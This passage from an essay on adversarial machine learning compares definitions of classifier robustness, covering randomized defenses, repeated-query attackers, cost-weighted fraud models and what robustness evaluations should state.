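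Doing nothing is the best choice under the weighted definition when attacks are rare enough. Gilmer and colleagues describe developers who deploy malware detectors on roughly this basis. The developers assume a motivated attacker could fool the detector, so they use it where attackers have little financial reason to try.

### Randomized inference

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) extends the pointwise definition to classifiers that use fresh randomness for each answer. In this version, the attacker chooses the change to the input that makes an error most likely over the classifier's random choices.

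Randomness can help under this definition. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. It reports accuracy under attack 0.13 and 0.18 higher than with adversarial training. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that picking one of several models at random never gives a higher adversarial risk than the worst of those models. Averaging the models' outputs has no such guarantee, and the paper constructs a case where averaging two models is worse than using either alone.

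Measured robustness gains from random ensembles may be too high because the attacks used to test them were weak. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) calls an attack "inconsistent" if it can miss an existing harmful change to an input that every model in the ensemble initially gets right. Testing with such an attack makes the ensemble look more robust than it is.

The average also assumes that the attacker has only one try. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who resubmits the same input until one answer is wrong, and calls this the "Nag Factor". If a classifier answers correctly 90% of the time on every input, only about 35% of inputs will have produced no error after ten tries each. If the classifier reused the same random choices every time, about 90% of inputs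 would have produced no error, because resubmitting an input would only repeat the answer.

An attacker who wants as many wrong answers as possible would prefer the classifier with fixed choices, because they can find one of the 10% of inputs that always fail and send it every time. The randomized classifier gets 10% of queries wrong whichever input the attacker sends. Randomness therefore helps a defender who wants to limit the total number of errors, but hurts one who must avoid even a single error.

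Lucas and colleagues found this weakness in randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, with the published setting of 100 noisy copies per image, the accuracy of randomized smoothing fell below that of a fixed-noise version as the attacker resubmitted the images. When a white-box attacker had only one try, the two versions were about equally accurate once they used five or more copies.

DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, had 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise but 67% when the noise was always the same. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and using three matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. An attacker who knew all three patterns could prepare for them together, so part of the 21-point gap between fixed and fresh noise may reflect a weakness of the attack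 rather than real protection.

### A defense that passed its own test

Gilmer and colleagues show how much the assessment of a defense can change with the definition. They examined an MNIST network adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and as of 2018 none had succeeded.

Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the same defense would stop someone trying to get a prohibited picture past a filter. That person can change the picture in obvious ways, as long as viewers can still tell what it shows. To simulate this, Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across each image in a random direction. This attack required no knowledge of the model and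 caused an error after a median of six queries.

Neither result breaks the defense under the rules that Carlini and colleagues proposed a year later, because the defense's designers never claimed it would resist such changes. Under those rules, attacks should stay within the defense's stated limits, although results outside them are still useful for showing where a defense has little value. Neither result affected the network's pointwise robustness at 0.3, but the network would not have protected anyone who used it as a content filter.

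### Matching the definition to the attacker

The right definition depends on what the attacker can choose. The table applies this to four cases.

| Case | Who chooses what | Definition | Number to report | Unjustified claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera in bad weather | The road supplies the sign and the weather disturbs the image; nobody searches for errors | Random change | Share of signs misread in each kind of weather, and how often that weather occurs | The camera resists tampering |
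| Spam campaign with a total budget | The spammer writes the messages and divides a fixed number of hours among them | Pooled budget | Share of spam delivered, for a range of total hours | The filter will stop any particular message |
| Fraud in a small share of transactions | Customers make most transactions; fraudsters choose and disguise the rest | Weighted by attack share | Expected loss for each model, at the attack share it would attract | The model is robust to fraud |
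| Public system with free queries | Attackers choose the input, its wording and the number of tries | Attacker picks and repeats the input | Effort that skilled attackers need for a first success, and whether they can reuse it | A low success rate per try makes the system safe |

The camera's error rate should be reported separately for each kind of weather, including good weather, because an overall average can hide where the errors occur. Suppose the camera misreads 20% of signs in ice storms and 0.01% otherwise, and ice storms affect one trip in 1,000. The overall error rate is only 0.03%, but two-thirds of the errors happen in ice storms.

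These figures provide little information about sabotage. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wanted a car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Signs also blow down in storms, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign however accurate its camera is.

For the spam campaign, the natural measure of distance is the time it takes to disguise a message. The earlier spammer's 500 hours for 10,000 messages allow an average of three minutes per message. Suppose a quarter of the messages need two minutes of work to get past the filter, a quarter need five and the other half need 20. With a strict limit of three minutes per message, only 25% would get through. A spammer who can pool the time would do the easy messages first and get 56% through, or 71% with 1,000 hours. Because the result depends on the time available, the developer should report results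 for a range of budgets.

Even the pooled figure is too low if the spammer can reuse a message. A message that took two minutes to disguise could go to all 10,000 recipients unless the filter recognizes copies. The pooled definition therefore suits campaigns where each message must be different. The fourth case covers spammers who can send copies.

The fraud model needs costs as well as error rates. Suppose a bank processes a million transactions a day, of which 0.1% are attacks. Wrongly blocking a customer costs $5, and missing an attack costs $500.

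| Model | Honest customers blocked | Attacks missed | Daily cost, 0.1% attacked | Daily cost, 0.01% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 60% | about $350,000 | about $80,000 |
| Defended | 1.5% | 30% | about $225,000 | about $90,000 |

The defended model is cheaper when attacks make up more than about one transaction in 6,000. If fraudsters would attack the ordinary model more often than the defended one, the bank should compare the two using a separate attack share for each.

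The error under attack should be measured using methods that fraudsters would actually use. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who got past a commercial phishing detector with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, without using gradients. In another of their examples, federal prosecutors said a man in New Jersey wore wigs to get fake driver's licenses past a face-recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. A low error rate under gradient attacks would not show that a model can resist either method.

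For the public system, tries should be counted per attacker, because limits per account are easy to get around. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that attackers can work together, open several accounts or hide behind a VPN, so their detector uses only the content of queries. If each try succeeds with probability 0.1% and each account allows 100 tries, an attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while an attacker with 50 accounts has a chance of more than 99%.

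A long search that finds no successful attack doesn't prove that nobody can break the system. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behavior. They still consider testing worthwhile because it can help prevent many attacks and make the rest too difficult for most attackers. The effort testers need to find their first successful attack measures that difficulty directly, provided they are as skilled and well equipped as the likely attackers.

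### What an evaluation must state

Carlini and colleagues (2019) ask that every defense come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a claim of security may be impossible to test, or so broad that anyone can refute it. They also warn against weakening the attacker artificially. Few real attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, and an attacker who doesn't know that a defense exists is too weak to be worth testing against.

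NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks in a similar way. For systems that make predictions, an attacker's goal can be to disrupt the service, cause wrong outputs or extract private information. The attacker's knowledge can be complete, partial or minimal, and the taxonomy lists six capabilities, including sending queries, changing inputs and altering the training data. Attackers who can alter the training data or the model itself fall outside all five definitions of adversarial risk, which assume a finished model.

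Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defense against changed inputs that have held up so far: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. All three lower or bound the pointwise risk, but they reduce accuracy or require more computation. A developer who worries mainly about repeated tries or a high attack share will also need other measures from the table.

Goals, knowledge and capabilities are a good start, but they don't determine which definition applies unless the developer spells them out. An evaluation should state:

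- which errors count, for example any wrong answer or only malware that passes as harmless
- who chooses the starting input
- which changes the attacker can make, how large they can be, and whether the budget is per input or pooled
- what the attacker knows about the model and the defense, and whether they can test a copy in private
- how many tries they get, what a failed try costs them, and how the system recognizes the same attacker again
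- what share of inputs comes from attackers, and how much more an error under attack costs than an ordinary one
- whether refusals and clean errors count as failures, and how the score treats random answers

In a good example from Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, the attacker wants the smallest change that causes an error, in as few queries as possible. The attacker sees only the model's final answers and doesn't know whether there is a detector. The defender sees the content of each query but not who sent it. The researchers report results after 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries, so readers can choose the figure closest to their own query limit.

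*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* treats a defense as effective against a given attack if the attack succeeds much less often or needs larger changes. A defense can be effective against one attack but not another, so a claim of effectiveness should name the attacks it is based on. When a stronger attack lowers a defense's published accuracy, say from 99% to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want later papers to use the lower figure.

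### Picking the definition that gives a pass

The strongest objection to choosing a definition for each case is that developers can pick whichever one their model satisfies. A company selling the noise-trained PRBench network could advertise its 99% robustness to random changes and omit its 0% accuracy under attack. A bank that didn't want to pay for a defense could assume a very low attack share. Each could defend its figures as correct under the definition it chose.

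The usual reply is that developers must choose the definition before testing and justify it with facts that others can check. Outsiders can often find out whether the public can query a system, whether an account is free, and whether the same model is for sale. If anyone can send queries for free, the developer has no good reason to report only how often a single attempt succeeds.

Fixing the definition in advance stops developers from switching after a bad result, but it does not ensure that the definition is relevant. The designers of the MNIST network stated their limit clearly and met it, and the network was still useless as a content filter. A developer could also test privately and then announce the definition that gave the best score. Letting a customer or regulator choose the definition would be safer. Vassilev and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to each organization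 because it depends so much on the application, so their taxonomy can't be used to make this choice.

Developers can make a favorable choice of definition easier to spot by also reporting the result under a stricter one. For the noise-trained network, they would report the 0% alongside the 99%.
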